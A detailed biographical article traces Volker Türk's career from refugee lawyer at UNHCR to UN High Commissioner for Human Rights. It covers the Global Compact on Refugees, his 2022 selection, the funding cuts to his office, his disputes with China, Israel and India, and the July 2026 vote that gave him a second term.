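# Volker Türk: from refugee lawyer to UN High Commissioner for Human Rights

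## Legal training in Austria and the UN refugee agency, to 2019

Volker Türk is an Austrian lawyer who has been the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights since October 2022. Before that, he spent nearly three decades at the UN refugee agency and three years on the Secretary-General's staff in New York. In July 2026 the General Assembly gave him a second term, which runs to October 2030.

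The UN High Commissioner for Refugees and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights are both based in Geneva, and people regularly confuse them. The High Commissioner for Refugees runs the refugee agency, UNHCR, which the General Assembly set up in December 1950. UNHCR is mainly an operational body. Its staff register refugees, deliver aid, find third countries for people who cannot stay where they are, and take up cases with border and asylum authorities. Its mandate covers particular groups, chiefly refugees and stateless people (those whom no country recognises as citizens). The High Commissioner for Human Rights heads the UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR), which is part of the UN Secretariat. Its mandate covers everyone, and it works mostly by monitoring, reporting and public criticism. Of the two posts, Türk has held only the human rights one. At UNHCR he rose to Assistant High Commissioner,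 the level below the High Commissioner and the deputy.

### International protection

Türk's field at UNHCR was international protection, the work of securing the legal safeguards owed to people whose own state cannot or will not protect them. Unlike a traveller in trouble abroad, a refugee cannot go to their consulate for help, because the danger comes from their own country. Türk and Nicholson, in *Refugee protection in international law*, called this a "protection vacuum". Refugee law developed to fill it, at first as a substitute for consular help and later as part of human rights law more broadly.

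The main treaty is the 1951 Refugee Convention, with a Protocol of 1967. The Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country with a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or "membership of a particular social group", who is unable or, because of that fear, unwilling to rely on their own state for protection. Its central rule, non-refoulement, forbids states from sending a refugee back to a place where their life or freedom is under threat. The rule applies wherever a state's officials act, including when they turn people away at the frontier or intercept them on the high seas.

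Article 33 of the Convention allows two exceptions, for refugees who seriously endanger the host country's security and for those whose grave criminal record makes them a continuing danger to the community. Human rights law narrows these exceptions, since the Convention Against Torture forbids returning anyone to torture. In *Suresh*, a case of January 2002, the Supreme Court of Canada accepted UNHCR's argument that states should not use Article 33 to take away rights that other treaties give to everyone. But the court called the rejection of deportation to torture only "virtually categoric", and Türk and Nicholson pointed out that "virtually" could fall short of an absolute ban.

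UNHCR supervises how states apply the 1951 Refugee Convention, and Article 35 obliges the parties to cooperate with it. It has no court and cannot impose penalties. Its lawyers monitor what governments and judges do, intervene when something goes wrong and publish guidance, but they can do this only as long as states tolerate it. In his doctoral thesis, Türk examined, among other questions, how much of such an arrangement is law.

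### Linz, Vienna and a thesis on UNHCR

Türk comes from Linz and took his first law degree there. The World Bank's speaker biography, *Volker Türk*, lists him as a research assistant at the university's Institute of Criminal Law from 1985 to 1988. In April 1989 he began a short contract at the UN's Vienna headquarters. In a profile for his departure, UNHCR (2019) traced his interest in the UN to his teens, when a teacher handed out copies of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in class, and noted that he still had his.

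He went to Geneva for his thesis in 1990, with a seven-month grant from the Austrian science ministry for research and an internship at UNHCR. He finished the thesis in Vienna in the summer of 1991 while working as assistant to his supervisor, the international lawyer Gerhard Hafner. The second examiner was Manfred Nowak, later the UN's special rapporteur on torture.

Türk (1992), in *Das Flüchtlingshochkommissariat der Vereinten Nationen (UNHCR)*, the published version, set out to analyse the agency in terms of international law: where it came from, which UN organs control it, what it may do and for whom. The preface starts from the view that refugee movements are indicators of human rights violations in a broad sense. It also presents UNHCR, with its unusual protection mandate, as a model for a more effective international system of human rights protection. (The list of abbreviations already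 has an entry for a "United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights". The General Assembly did not create that post until December 1993.)

The most contestable part of the book concerns resolutions. General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations to states, but Türk argued that states must at least consider most of those about UNHCR in good faith and explain what they do or fail to do about them. He went further on Article 35 of the Convention, in which the parties promise to cooperate with UNHCR. Because the agency's rules keep changing, he read the article as a "dynamic reference" to those rules as they stand at any time. On this reading, the parties are bound by the agency's handbook on deciding refugee claims and by the conclusions of its Executive Committee, a body of member states.

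That second step is hard to accept. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice helps determine a treaty's meaning when it establishes that the parties agree, but a handbook written by UNHCR is evidence only of UNHCR's view. Promising to cooperate with an agency is also different from promising to follow its manual. The weaker claim, that states have a duty to consider the handbook and give reasons, is much easier to defend, and a similar idea reappeared in 2018 in Türk's largest project at UNHCR.

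Türk wrote a chapter of nearly twenty pages on the right of UNHCR's Vienna office to be heard in Austrian asylum cases, but a new Austrian asylum law made it outdated on 1 June 1992. He had left Austria by then and had signed the preface in Kuwait in April.

### Kuwait and the field posts

Türk joined UNHCR in Kuwait in 1991 as a Junior Professional Officer, an entry-level post that governments fund to give young people experience in the UN. Austria's foreign ministry funded his. Kuwait had just emerged from the Iraqi occupation and the first Gulf War, many people were in detention, and the conflict had left others stateless. Türk was the officer in charge. By UNHCR's account, he got some people out of detention, had others resettled in a third country, and negotiated access to education for stateless people. This was fairly typical protection work. The people he helped had no embassy to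 call, and UNHCR could not order the Kuwaiti authorities to act.

He then served as UNHCR's Representative (head of office) in Malaysia, Assistant Chief of Mission in Kosovo and in Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Regional Protection Coordinator in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Sources disagree on the dates. The World Bank biography spreads his field posts over 1991 to March 2008. The Humanitarian Congress' *Volker Türk* (2019), otherwise almost the same text, puts them all between 2004 and March 2008, which cannot be right for Kuwait, given where he signed his preface. Neither dates the posts individually. The dates of his time at headquarters in Geneva, 2000 to 2004, do seem firm, so the field posts fall before or after that.

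### The Global Consultations and the 2003 volume

In Geneva he was Chief of the Protection Policy and Legal Advice Section, with particular responsibility for the Global Consultations on International Protection. UNHCR launched these in 2000, ahead of the Convention's fiftieth anniversary. States were interpreting the treaty differently, and some were giving people who qualified as refugees lesser forms of protection. The attacks of 11 September 2001 then gave governments new reasons to tighten asylum rules.

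The consultations ran on three tracks. The political track ended in a meeting of the Convention's parties in Geneva in December 2001, where they unanimously reaffirmed their commitment to the treaty, as UNHCR's *Global Consultations* records. Another track dealt with operational problems such as mass arrivals. The third, for lawyers, produced the book. UNHCR commissioned papers on nine disputed points of refugee law and put them to expert roundtables in Lisbon, Cambridge, San Remo and Geneva between May and November 2001. Each roundtable issued "summary conclusions", which committed neither the individual participants nor UNHCR. Because UNHCR chose the participants itself, from government, the courts, universities and NGOs, the conclusions carry only the authority of a well-chosen panel. The contributors then revised their papers, and Türk edited the result with Erika Feller, who directed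 UNHCR's protection department, and Frances Nicholson, a research consultant. *Refugee Protection in International Law* runs to more than 700 pages.

The drafters added the phrase "particular social group" to the refugee definition late and did not explain it, and it became the least clear of the five grounds. It matters a great deal in practice because women fleeing gender-related violence and gay people often have no other ground that fits. Courts in the common-law countries had developed two tests. Those in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States leaned towards asking whether members share a protected characteristic, meaning one they cannot change (sex, ethnicity, a past occupation) or one so basic to human dignity that nobody should have to give it up. Australian courts asked whether a common characteristic sets the group apart in the eyes of society.

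The two tests usually give the same result, but not always. Shopkeepers are likely to fail the first test, because they can close their shops and keeping a shop is hardly fundamental to human dignity. They may pass the second in a society that regards them as a distinct class. A court that uses only one test will therefore turn away some people whom a court using the other would protect.

Defining a group by persecution alone would also be circular, because everyone who suffers persecution would then belong to a group and the other four grounds would be pointless. Türk and Nicholson quoted an Australian judge's example. Left-handed men are not a particular social group, but if a government began persecuting them, people would soon come to see them as one. Left-handedness would then define the group, and the persecution would only make the group visible.

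In his paper on this point, the American scholar T. Alexander Aleinikoff proposed combining the two tests, and the San Remo roundtable agreed. A Council of Europe working group took the roundtable's conclusions as its starting point in March 2002, and UNHCR adopted the idea in guidelines that May. Under the guidelines, a group qualifies if its members share a characteristic other than their risk of persecution, or if society perceives them as a group. But the guidelines are only advisory, and in 2004 the European Union wrote its own definition into law with "and" where UNHCR had "or", so an applicant must pass both tests.

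The Convention does not define "persecution", and Türk and Nicholson thought that attempts by some scholars and governments to define it were a mistake. They argued that persecution had proved "all too adaptable" over history, and that a definition based on the past might exclude new forms. An open term allows a generous court to read it widely, but also allows a hostile government to read it narrowly. They accepted that risk and relied on human rights law to steer interpretation in the right direction.

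### Management, then protection again

From April 2008 to September 2009, while UNHCR was restructuring, Türk was in charge of its organisational development and management. UNHCR credits him with a central part in developing a framework that set out what each manager was accountable for, a common method for assessing needs across its operations, and its Global Strategic Priorities.

He then became Director of the Division of International Protection. The division kept using the method of the Global Consultations for newer problems. UNHCR's *Expert Meetings* lists roundtables on people fleeing armed conflict (Cape Town, 2012), on temporary protection (San Remo, 2013) and on the wider refugee definition in Latin America's Cartagena Declaration (Montevideo, 2013). It is unclear how much of this was Türk's own work, but UNHCR says he spearheaded its #IBelong campaign to end statelessness, the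 problem he had first met in Kuwait. He left the division in February 2015 to become Assistant High Commissioner for Protection, and the following year he took on the Global Compact on Refugees.

### The Global Compact on Refugees

The Refugee Convention sets out what a state owes to refugees who reach it, but it contains almost nothing about what other states owe to that state. Betts (2019), in *The Global Compact on Refugees*, described the result as an asymmetry of power in which law governs asylum but politics governs the sharing of responsibility, so geography determines which states host refugees. In 2018, ten countries hosted 63 per cent of the refugees under UNHCR's responsibility, and ten donors supplied 93 per cent of its funding.

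In September 2016 all 193 UN members adopted the New York Declaration for Refugees and Migrants, which called for two compacts. Governments negotiated the migration compact themselves but asked UNHCR to consult widely and propose a text for the refugee compact. Türk led that process. His staff held five thematic discussions in 2017 and tested the new approach in 14 countries. They circulated a "zero draft" in January 2018 and revised it through six rounds of formal consultations between February and July, receiving more than 500 written submissions. Türk responded to criticism of the first draft in an interview with Alfred (2018), in *U.N. Official*. At the last round, states made 82 statements in two days, and most refrained from requesting further changes.

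UNHCR controlled the drafting throughout, so this was not an ordinary negotiation. That probably helps explain how a text on such a divisive subject was ready in 18 months. It also meant that host countries seeking firm commitments from richer ones had to persuade UNHCR, which also had to keep the richer countries' support.

The compact has four aims: to ease the pressure on host countries, make refugees more self-reliant, open more routes to third countries, and support conditions in which people can return home voluntarily. Its main mechanism is the Global Refugee Forum, a ministerial meeting held every four years, with a review halfway between. States and others bring pledges, which can be money, technical help, resettlement places, or changes to a state's own law, such as letting refugees work. At later meetings they report on the results.

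Support Platforms are groups of states that raise money and political backing for one host country in a particular crisis and look for solutions to that crisis. The compact also involves development lenders from the start, so that a host country can expand its own schools and clinics for both refugees and locals instead of running a separate system in camps. The World Bank had already put up an extra $2 billion for poor countries with many refugees. In UNHCR's *Remarks to the informal exchange with Member States on the global compact* (2018), Türk stressed that such development money had to come on top of existing aid.

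Each state decides what to contribute, and may contribute nothing. UNHCR had spoken of a text "created in consensus", but in November 2018 the resolution containing it went to a vote in the General Assembly's Third Committee. The full Assembly adopted it on 17 December by 181 votes to two, according to *Refugee and Asylum-Seeking Children*, with the Dominican Republic, Eritrea and Libya abstaining. The votes against came from Hungary and the United States, which was UNHCR's largest donor.

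### The objection that it binds nobody

Critics focused on the compact's voluntary character, and two of them had written for the 2003 volume. The International Journal of Refugee Law's special issue, *The 2018 Global Compacts on Refugees and Migration* (2018), included an article by Türk and one by James Hathaway titled "The Global Cop-Out on Refugees". In the same issue, Aleinikoff (2019), who had written the earlier paper on social groups, raised a different concern. He noted in *The Unfinished Work of the Global Compact on Refugees* that the promised money came without any condition that host states guarantee refugees' rights. The compact therefore does not require donors to pay or host states to protect refugees.

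Türk gave several answers of uneven quality. The most candid was that no stronger text was available. He told governments in July 2018 that the main host countries, "and all of us really", would have wanted firmer language on sharing responsibility. Gammeltoft-Hansen (2018) supports him in *Compromises and Commitments*, judging that states seem to have treated the non-binding form as a precondition for wide support. The vote is further evidence, since the United States opposed even a non-binding text, and it is hard to imagine a binding one winning more support.

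He also argued that the answer did not necessarily lie in "more law". Tadjbakhsh, reading out a speech on his behalf in *The promise and potential of the global compact on refugees*, said that the existing law needed to be applied in good faith. This makes sense for pushbacks at borders, which already break the law and which a new treaty would not obviously prevent. But applying the Convention more faithfully would not fix responsibility-sharing, described in the same speech as a "perennial gap". It would bring no money to Lebanon, for example, because the Convention never required anyone to send it.

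Türk also cited a historical precedent in an interview with UNHCR about the New York Declaration. He said the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had itself begun in 1948 as a political text that people dismissed as aspirational, but went on to revolutionise human rights. The precedent is real, but states also turned much of the Universal Declaration into two binding covenants in 1966, and nothing in the compact commits them to a similar step.

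In *The Promise and Potential of the Global Compact on Refugees*, Turk (2019) took the fact that there was a vote at all as a sign that states attach weight to the text, and that a non-binding document can influence what they do. The first inference seems right, since governments rarely bother to oppose something they think meaningless. A vote cannot establish the second, which would take a count of the pledges states kept. Before the first Global Refugee Forum, Farida Bena of the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, was already asking in Devex's *Can the Global Refugee Forum deliver what the UN compact is missing* how anyone would know whether states had delivered.

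A later criticism is more awkward for Türk because it starts from his premise that the existing law is sound. Arnold-Fernández (2023) argued in *The Global Compact on Refugees* that the compact, which was meant to stand beside the Convention, had in practice replaced it as the main subject of talks between states about refugees. If so, governments now spend more time on what they might volunteer to do and less on their existing obligations. Türk's case depends on the two instruments working together and on UNHCR continuing to press states to comply with the Convention, which is binding.

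Türk left UNHCR in July 2019 for the Secretary-General's office in New York, before the first forum met that December.

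## Policy work for the Secretary-General and the 2022 appointment

The Executive Office of the Secretary-General, established in 1946, is on the 38th floor of UN headquarters in New York. It handles work that the Secretary-General doesn't pass to a department, including relations with member states and policy coordination. Global Observatory's *The Next Secretary-General's First Decision* (2026) describes three key figures in the office. The chef de cabinet runs the office and, in practice, handles much of the organisation's management. The deputy secretary-general does whatever the Secretary-General delegates. A policy official tries to get the UN's many departments and agencies to follow the Secretary-General's priorities.

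António Guterres gave Türk the policy job in 2019. The two had worked together at UNHCR, which Guterres led before he became Secretary-General. Kofi Annan had created the post in 1997. It lapsed during Ban Ki-moon's second term and Guterres revived it, so its importance has depended heavily on the Secretary-General.

### From strategic coordination to policy

Türk's first title was Assistant Secretary-General for Strategic Coordination. According to the United Nations' *Mr. Volker Türk of Austria* (2019), he reported to the chef de cabinet and was responsible for keeping the analysis that reached Guterres consistent across politics, peacekeeping, development, humanitarian aid, human rights and the rule of law. He also chaired the Deputies Committee and was secretary to two groups of more senior officials, the Executive Committee and the Senior Management Group. Someone in that position can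 influence which disagreements reach the Secretary-General, and in what form. But whereas Türk had led protection work around the world at UNHCR, in New York he mostly had to persuade people who ran their own departments.

Guterres appointed Türk Under-Secretary-General for Policy in January 2022. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Volker Türk of Austria Under-Secretary-General for Policy* states that Guterres "announced today" the appointment, and the United Nations library dates that press release to 20 January 2022. Two other sources suggest that he started in 2021, since UN News' *Volker Türk appointed new UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* and OHCHR's *Volker Türk appointed as United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2022) both date his previous post from 2019 to 2021.

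The promotion changed Türk's rank more than his work. According to Global Observatory, Guterres abolished another senior adviser's post and raised Türk's to the same level, keeping its existing terms of reference. The announcement did add a new priority, following up on the report *Our Common Agenda*, and also listed coordination on Guterres's "Call to Action for Human Rights".

### The Call to Action for Human Rights

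Guterres launched the Call to Action at the Human Rights Council on 24 February 2020, about seven months after Türk arrived in New York. *The Highest Aspiration* (Guterres, 2020) sets out seven areas for extra effort: sustainable development, crises, equality for women, public participation, the rights of future generations, collective action, and "new frontiers". Most of the actions are instructions to the UN itself, and governments took on no new obligations. For example, UN country teams were to analyse human rights risks before acting, and UN leaders in the field were to get guidance on defending civic space, meaning people's freedom to organise, protest and publish.

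Digital technology comes under "new frontiers". Guterres warned of surveillance, censorship and online harassment, and of people losing social protection when welfare systems go digital. He said little about AI, describing it as a tool that can amplify the effects of other technologies, such as facial recognition, and wanted its governance to ensure "fairness, accountability, explainability and transparency". His firmest demand was a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He also promised that the UN would work with companies, especially social media companies, to apply the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, non-binding standards from 2011.

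Marc Limon, who directs the Universal Rights Group, a think tank, called the Call to Action "a missed opportunity" in *URG's verdict on the UN Secretary-General's 'Call to Action'*. Other critics thought it spread the UN's attention too widely. Lynch (2022), in *Who is Volker Türk?*, reported their worry that it diluted the focus on civil and political rights, and added that it brought the UN closer to China, which prefers to talk about development. The text only partly supports this criticism. Guterres wrote that it would be "equally misguided" to think economic and social rights could satisfy people's yearning for freedom, and he gave civic space its own chapter. The critics' argument about emphasis is stronger, since seven priorities must compete for the same staff and money.

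### Our Common Agenda

UN members requested the second document, the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), in their 2020 declaration on the organisation's 75th anniversary. Guterres published it in September 2021, and it covers far more than human rights. He called for a global COVID-19 vaccination plan, social protection for the four billion people who had none, and measures of progress to complement GDP. He proposed to protect the interests of future generations through a declaration, a special envoy and a new role for the Trusteeship Council, a UN body that once supervised territories on their way to independence. He also proposed an "Emergency Platform" to bring governments and others together in a complex global crisis, and a Summit of the Future to reach agreement on many of his proposals.

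Guterres also wanted everyone to have internet access by 2030, as a basic human right. At the time, 3.8 billion people were offline. He argued that governance had not kept pace with an internet dominated by commercial interests, and that large technology companies had come to decide difficult social questions "without the responsibilities commensurate with their outsized profits".

Guterres's remedy was a Global Digital Compact, which governments, companies, civil society and the UN would prepare together for agreement at the Summit of the Future. It would set out shared principles on issues including connecting people who are offline, keeping the internet from fragmenting, giving people choices about how others use their data, and applying human rights online. It might also introduce criteria for accountability for discrimination and misleading content. States adopted a version in 2024.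 Guterres was more cautious about autonomous weapons than in 2020, suggesting "internationally agreed limits" rather than the ban demanded in the Call to Action.

It is hard to establish how much of the Call to Action or *Our Common Agenda* is Türk's own work. Lynch wrote that he "spearheaded" the Call to Action. Ish-Hurwitz wrote in *Who is Volker Türk?*, an article for the Universal Rights Group, that he "stewarded" both. The UN's statements mention only his coordination of the follow-up. According to a United Nations web page, the Executive Office led *Our Common Agenda*, with support from the UN Foundation and the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank. Türk was in charge of strategic coordination in that office while both texts were being developed, so he probably had a substantial part in them. But none of these accounts links him to a particular proposal, including the digital compact.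 The UN's detailed brief on the compact, *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), which had a section on governing AI, came out seven months after he left for Geneva.

### What the High Commissioner may do

States first discussed a UN commissioner for human rights in 1951, on a proposal from Uruguay. The General Assembly did not create the post until 20 December 1993, when it adopted resolution 48/141 without a vote. The resolution's text, *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (UN General Assembly, 1994), makes the High Commissioner the official with "principal responsibility" for the UN's human rights work.

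The High Commissioner is responsible for promoting and protecting all human rights, including the right to development, and for coordinating human rights work across the UN. The High Commissioner also gives states advice and technical help when they ask for it, carries out tasks assigned by the UN's human rights bodies, and makes recommendations to them. The High Commissioner reports every year to the General Assembly and to the Human Rights Council, which replaced the Commission on Human Rights in 2006.

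Under the resolution, the High Commissioner cannot give a government orders, enter a country without its consent or punish violations. The text does not mention companies, so in dealing with a technology company the High Commissioner can rely only on the general duty to protect rights, persuasion, publicity and any pressure states choose to add.

The resolution also allows two different ways of doing the job. A High Commissioner who prefers private talks can cite its instructions to "engage in a dialogue with all Governments" and to respect their sovereignty and domestic jurisdiction. One who denounces governments in public can cite its description of human rights as a legitimate concern of the international community and its call for "an active role" in preventing further violations.

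Under a single clause, the Secretary-General appoints the High Commissioner and the General Assembly approves the choice, both with "due regard to geographical rotation". The term is four years, renewable once. The clause does not require an advertisement, a shortlist or a public hearing. The Security Council's five permanent members have no veto, though Guterres typically consulted them before choosing, according to a Reuters report carried by GMA News. Since the Assembly had approved every earlier nominee by consensus, the Secretary-General effectively made the decision. Once in office, the High Commissioner works "under the direction and authority" of the Secretary-General.

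### The 2022 selection

Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, announced on 13 June 2022 that she would not seek a second term. Rights groups and some Western governments had criticised her visit to China the month before, but she denied any connection. She said she had decided two months earlier, before the trip, and had told Guterres (Farge and Roelf, 2022).

Guterres may have known since about April that he needed a successor to Bachelet by 1 September. UNA-UK, a British association that campaigns on UN affairs, noted that the search began little more than two months before her term ended. Applications closed on 27 July. UNA-UK understood that about 50 people applied, and that a panel with one civil society representative interviewed longlisted candidates in August. Bachelet left on 31 August, minutes after publishing a report on China's treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. No successor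 was in place, so her deputy, Nada Al-Nashif, stood in.

The UN withheld the applicants' names, citing privacy, so the names of Türk's rivals come from the press. A Reuters report carried by VOA, *Austria's Turk Becomes UN Human Rights Chief* (2022), named Federico Villegas, an Argentine diplomat, and Adama Dieng of Senegal, a former UN adviser on preventing genocide. *Will It Be a Technocrat or an Advocate?* (Donaldson and Teimory, 2022) had earlier listed Türk among the rumoured candidates, along with Ilze Brands Kehris of Latvia, Ivan Šimonović of Croatia and Kang Kyung-wha of South Korea. UN Watch (2022) listed several more, including Edward Ndopu, a South African campaigner who had announced his own candidacy.

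Regional rotation did not obviously favour Türk, an Austrian. The Western group of states had already supplied two High Commissioners, Mary Robinson of Ireland and Louise Arbour of Canada, while Eastern Europe had never had one.

Guterres sent Türk's name to the Assembly late on 7 September, and the Assembly approved it by consensus the next day. China and the United States both accepted him but had different expectations. China's representative hoped he would observe objectivity and "non-politicization", while the US representative said he must be willing to call out abuses "wherever they occur".

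### Complaints about the process and the choice

In June, more than 60 human rights organisations had asked Guterres for an open, merit-based selection process with wide consultation. After Guterres chose Türk, the International Service for Human Rights, a Geneva NGO, called the process "opaque". Its director argued in *Volker Türk to be appointed next UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* that Guterres had missed a chance to build the new High Commissioner's legitimacy and authority.

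The selection process can fairly be called opaque, though it was not entirely closed. UNA-UK (2022) acknowledged in a letter that the UN had published a job description, used formal selection criteria, advertised the post and invited nominations from all member states. But the UN had gone backwards in one respect, because in 2018 Guterres's office had promised to ask states and NGOs specifically to nominate women, and in 2022 it gave no such assurance. UNA-UK also asked whether the UN would publish the nationality and gender of the people it interviewed, as the UN's own inspectors had recommended in 2011.

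Amina Mohammed, the deputy secretary-general, led the selection and defended it in a letter of 1 September (United Nations, 2022). She wrote that Guterres was following resolution 48/141 and using his discretion "with great care", and that civil society's points had received due consideration. She had met NGOs on 25 August, after applications closed and interviews were probably well under way. Guterres did follow the resolution, but that is a weak defence because the resolution requires so little.

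Some suspected Guterres had settled on Türk in advance. Donaldson and Teimory thought the tight deadline raised the question of a preferred candidate, and UNA-UK heard from several sources before the nomination that Türk was the favourite. Ish-Hurwitz wondered whether the January promotion had been "perhaps setting him up" for the post. None of this proves it, and by Bachelet's account the promotion came about three months before she told Guterres she was leaving. But the late start was avoidable and favoured someone Guterres already knew.

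Critics of the choice itself doubted that a close adviser to Guterres would be independent. Guterres preferred to reprimand governments in private, and some advocates feared that he wanted more control over a politically sensitive office. Kenneth Roth, who had just left as head of Human Rights Watch, declined to comment on Türk, but told Lynch that any credible High Commissioner should already have shown that they could criticise powerful governments. A UN diplomat called it "a very weak appointment" because so few people had heard of Türk. Most of his predecessors had arrived with a public reputation, as presidents, judges or ministers.

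His supporters pointed to his record at UNHCR, where he had challenged the European policy of returning asylum seekers to the first European country they entered. Simon Adams of the Center for Victims of Torture remembered him as "a little braver than your average U.N. diplomat". Adams had attended Türk's monthly meetings with NGOs in New York and praised his willingness to hear criticism of Guterres, though another participant said Türk came only to deliver messages. Ish-Hurwitz argued that an insider would know how to get the rest of the UN to work with the human rights office. He also noted that Sérgio Vieira de Mello, High Commissioner until his death in the 2003 bombing of the UN's Baghdad headquarters, had spent most of his career at UNHCR.

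The most specific evidence against Türk was a June 2019 speech in which he said that UNHCR could not both deliver aid and investigate violations, because it would lose access to people in need and endanger its staff. Guterres's spokesman replied that Türk had been responsible for the safety of aid workers at the time. That is a good answer, since an aid agency and a human rights office have different jobs, but it leaves open how Türk would act when his job was to investigate and criticise. He took office on 17 October 2022.

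## First term and the vote on a second, 2022 to 2026

Türk's practical priorities when he started in October 2022 were a stronger presence in the countries where violations happen and more money for an office he considered underfunded. By early 2026 he was cutting staff and asking donors for less than he had requested the year before.

### Money and staff

The UN Human Rights Office is funded mainly by a regular budget, which the General Assembly approves and states pay for through compulsory dues, and by voluntary contributions from governments and other donors. Both fell short in 2025. According to eNCA's *UN human rights agency in 'survival mode'*, the office received $191.5 million of its approved regular budget of $246 million and $257.8 million of the $500 million Türk had asked donors for, about 60 per cent of the combined total. Türk put the year's shortfall at only $90 million, presumably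 because the office never expects to raise its whole appeal.

The office lost roughly 300 of its 2,000 staff. According to ISHR's *UN financial crisis* (2026), a compilation of public statements about the cuts, the office closed or greatly reduced its presence in 17 countries, including Colombia, Mexico, Myanmar and Chad. JURIST's *UN human rights office launches $400M funding appeal* (2026) reported that its staff carried out 5,000 monitoring missions in 2025, down from 11,000 in 2024. This drop is probably the best single measure of what happened to Türk's first priority, although he did reach agreement on a new office in Somalia in 2026.

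The Assembly approved $224.3 million for 2026, which UN News (2026) put at 10 per cent less than the year before. It also cut 117 posts. Nearly all were already vacant because of a hiring freeze, so the cut mostly made existing gaps permanent. By 9 February the office had received a fifth of its regular budget for the year. Le Poidevin (2026) reported that Türk asked donors for $400 million and told them the office was in "survival mode". Because of the cuts, the office did not expect to deliver a report on human rights on the internet that the Human Rights Council had requested.

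Most of this was outside Türk's control. Human Rights Watch (2025) blamed the UN's cash crisis largely on states that had not paid their dues in full and on time, including the United States and China. The United States had been the office's largest voluntary donor, giving $36 million in 2024, but it stopped giving in 2025, according to CaribbeanetRoundup's *UN rights chief warns his office is in 'survival mode'*. European governments also gave less. Even with another $36 million from the United States, voluntary funding would have been more than $200 million short of the appeal.

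### Human Rights 75 and daily practice

Türk's main project in 2023, his first full year, was Human Rights 75, which marked the 75th anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He used it to seek new commitments from governments on subjects such as women's and children's rights, disability and climate change. These commitments were voluntary, like those under the Global Compact on Refugees. In June 2026 he launched a Global Alliance for Human Rights, looking ahead to the declaration's 80th anniversary in December 2028.

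Türk criticises governments publicly and also talks to them in private. His main platform for criticism is the global update, a regular speech to the Human Rights Council that covers dozens of countries. The private talks are harder to follow, but he has described one case in which he had more leverage than he usually has. He told the BBC that during the 2024 protests in Bangladesh, the UN had warned the army that it could lose its peacekeeping roles if it helped to suppress the protests.

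### China and the Xinjiang report

Türk took over responsibility for following up on Bachelet's parting report, which found that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity.

In his global update of March 2024, he credited China with progress in reducing poverty and called on it to carry out his office's recommendations on Xinjiang and Tibet. He also urged it to release human rights defenders and lawyers held for "picking quarrels and making trouble", a vague criminal offence. He was blunter in his June 2026 speech, recorded in UNOG Newsroom's *HRC 62* (2026), in which he said he was "very concerned" about counterterrorism and assimilation policies in Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Tibet, and called on China to repeal its new law on ethnic unity. He has also raised individual cases, including that of the Hong Kong media owner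 Jimmy Lai.

China denies persecuting the Uyghurs and maintains that its policies in Xinjiang rooted out terrorism and religious extremism.

Other critics thought Türk had done far too little. According to UN Watch (2026), Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, wrote that Türk "hasn't voiced a single word of public criticism". Taken literally, this is wrong, since Türk had criticised China's policies in Xinjiang before the Human Rights Council five weeks earlier. A narrower complaint holds up better, because the passages on Xinjiang in his 2024 and 2026 speeches neither repeated the finding about crimes against humanity nor mentioned the mass detentions that led to it.

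Türk's office replied that he used both private engagement with Beijing and public advocacy. Roth called this "an admission that he is doing nothing", according to AP's *UN human rights chief wins second term despite opposition* (2026). His conclusion doesn't follow, but outsiders can't check what private talks achieve, and the reply, as AP reported it, cited no results in Xinjiang.

### Gaza and India

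In March 2024 Türk told the BBC that Israel might be using starvation as a weapon of war in Gaza, which would be a war crime if intent were proven. Intent matters because the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, defines the crime as intentionally starving civilians as a method of warfare, for example by wilfully blocking relief supplies. Israel's economy minister, Nir Barkat, called the warning "total nonsense – a totally irresponsible thing to say".

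Türk has been similarly careful about the word "genocide". Independent UN experts have accused Israel of it, which Israel denies. Some of Türk's critics wanted him to make the same accusation, but he has not. Genocide also depends on proof of intent to destroy a group, so his position is at least consistent.

He has been much less guarded about the actions of Israeli forces. In June 2026 he told the Human Rights Council that they had killed almost 1,000 Palestinians in Gaza since the ceasefire of October 2025, most of them civilians. He also reported that Hamas had killed at least 82 Palestinians over the same period. He called a series of Israeli actions and statements "totally illegal", including the annexation of West Bank land and senior officials' talk of removing all Palestinians from Gaza. The following month, Israel's representative told the General Assembly that Türk's office had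 taken an "unprofessional, politically motivated approach".

The dispute with India was milder. In early 2024 Türk spoke of "increasing restrictions on civic space" there, and of hate speech and discrimination against minorities, especially Muslims. India's ambassador in Geneva, Arindam Bagchi, called the remarks "unwarranted" and said they did not reflect the reality of the world's largest democracy. This did not answer Türk's specific complaints, since a country can hold competitive elections and still restrict NGOs. In June 2026 Türk welcomed Indian court decisions granting bail to human rights defenders after long pretrial detention and urged the authorities to release them immediately. India was not among the states that voted against him in July.

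### The vote of 24 July 2026

Guterres, whose own term ends on 31 December 2026, wrote to the UN's regional groups in July to say he intended to reappoint Türk. The African group had no objection, but several Latin American countries objected, including Argentina, Nicaragua and Paraguay.

Guterres made the formal request on 17 July, according to *Vote of the UN General Assembly to reappoint Volker Türk* (Ultes, 2026). The US representative complained that the item had appeared on the agenda only on 20 July and that states could not read the proposal until 22 July, two days before the meeting.

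The Assembly voted three times. The first vote was on a United States motion to postpone the decision until the end of the following week. Argentina supported the motion, and Ireland opposed it on behalf of the European Union. It failed by 63 votes to 27, with 47 abstentions.

Russia then proposed that Türk's new term end on 31 December 2026, the same day as Guterres's. It argued that the next Secretary-General should be free to choose their own human rights chief. Ireland replied that this would give Türk a term of 81 days, although the 1993 resolution creating the post specifies four years. The Assembly rejected Russia's proposal by 71 votes to 19, with 52 abstentions.

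The Assembly approved Guterres's proposal by 144 votes to 10, with 13 abstentions. The new term runs from 12 October 2026 to 11 October 2030. According to the United Nations' *After Heated Debate, General Assembly Reappoints UN High Commission for Human Rights*, the ten opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Nicaragua, Trinidad and Tobago, and the military-run Sahel states of Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso. Another 26 states were absent.

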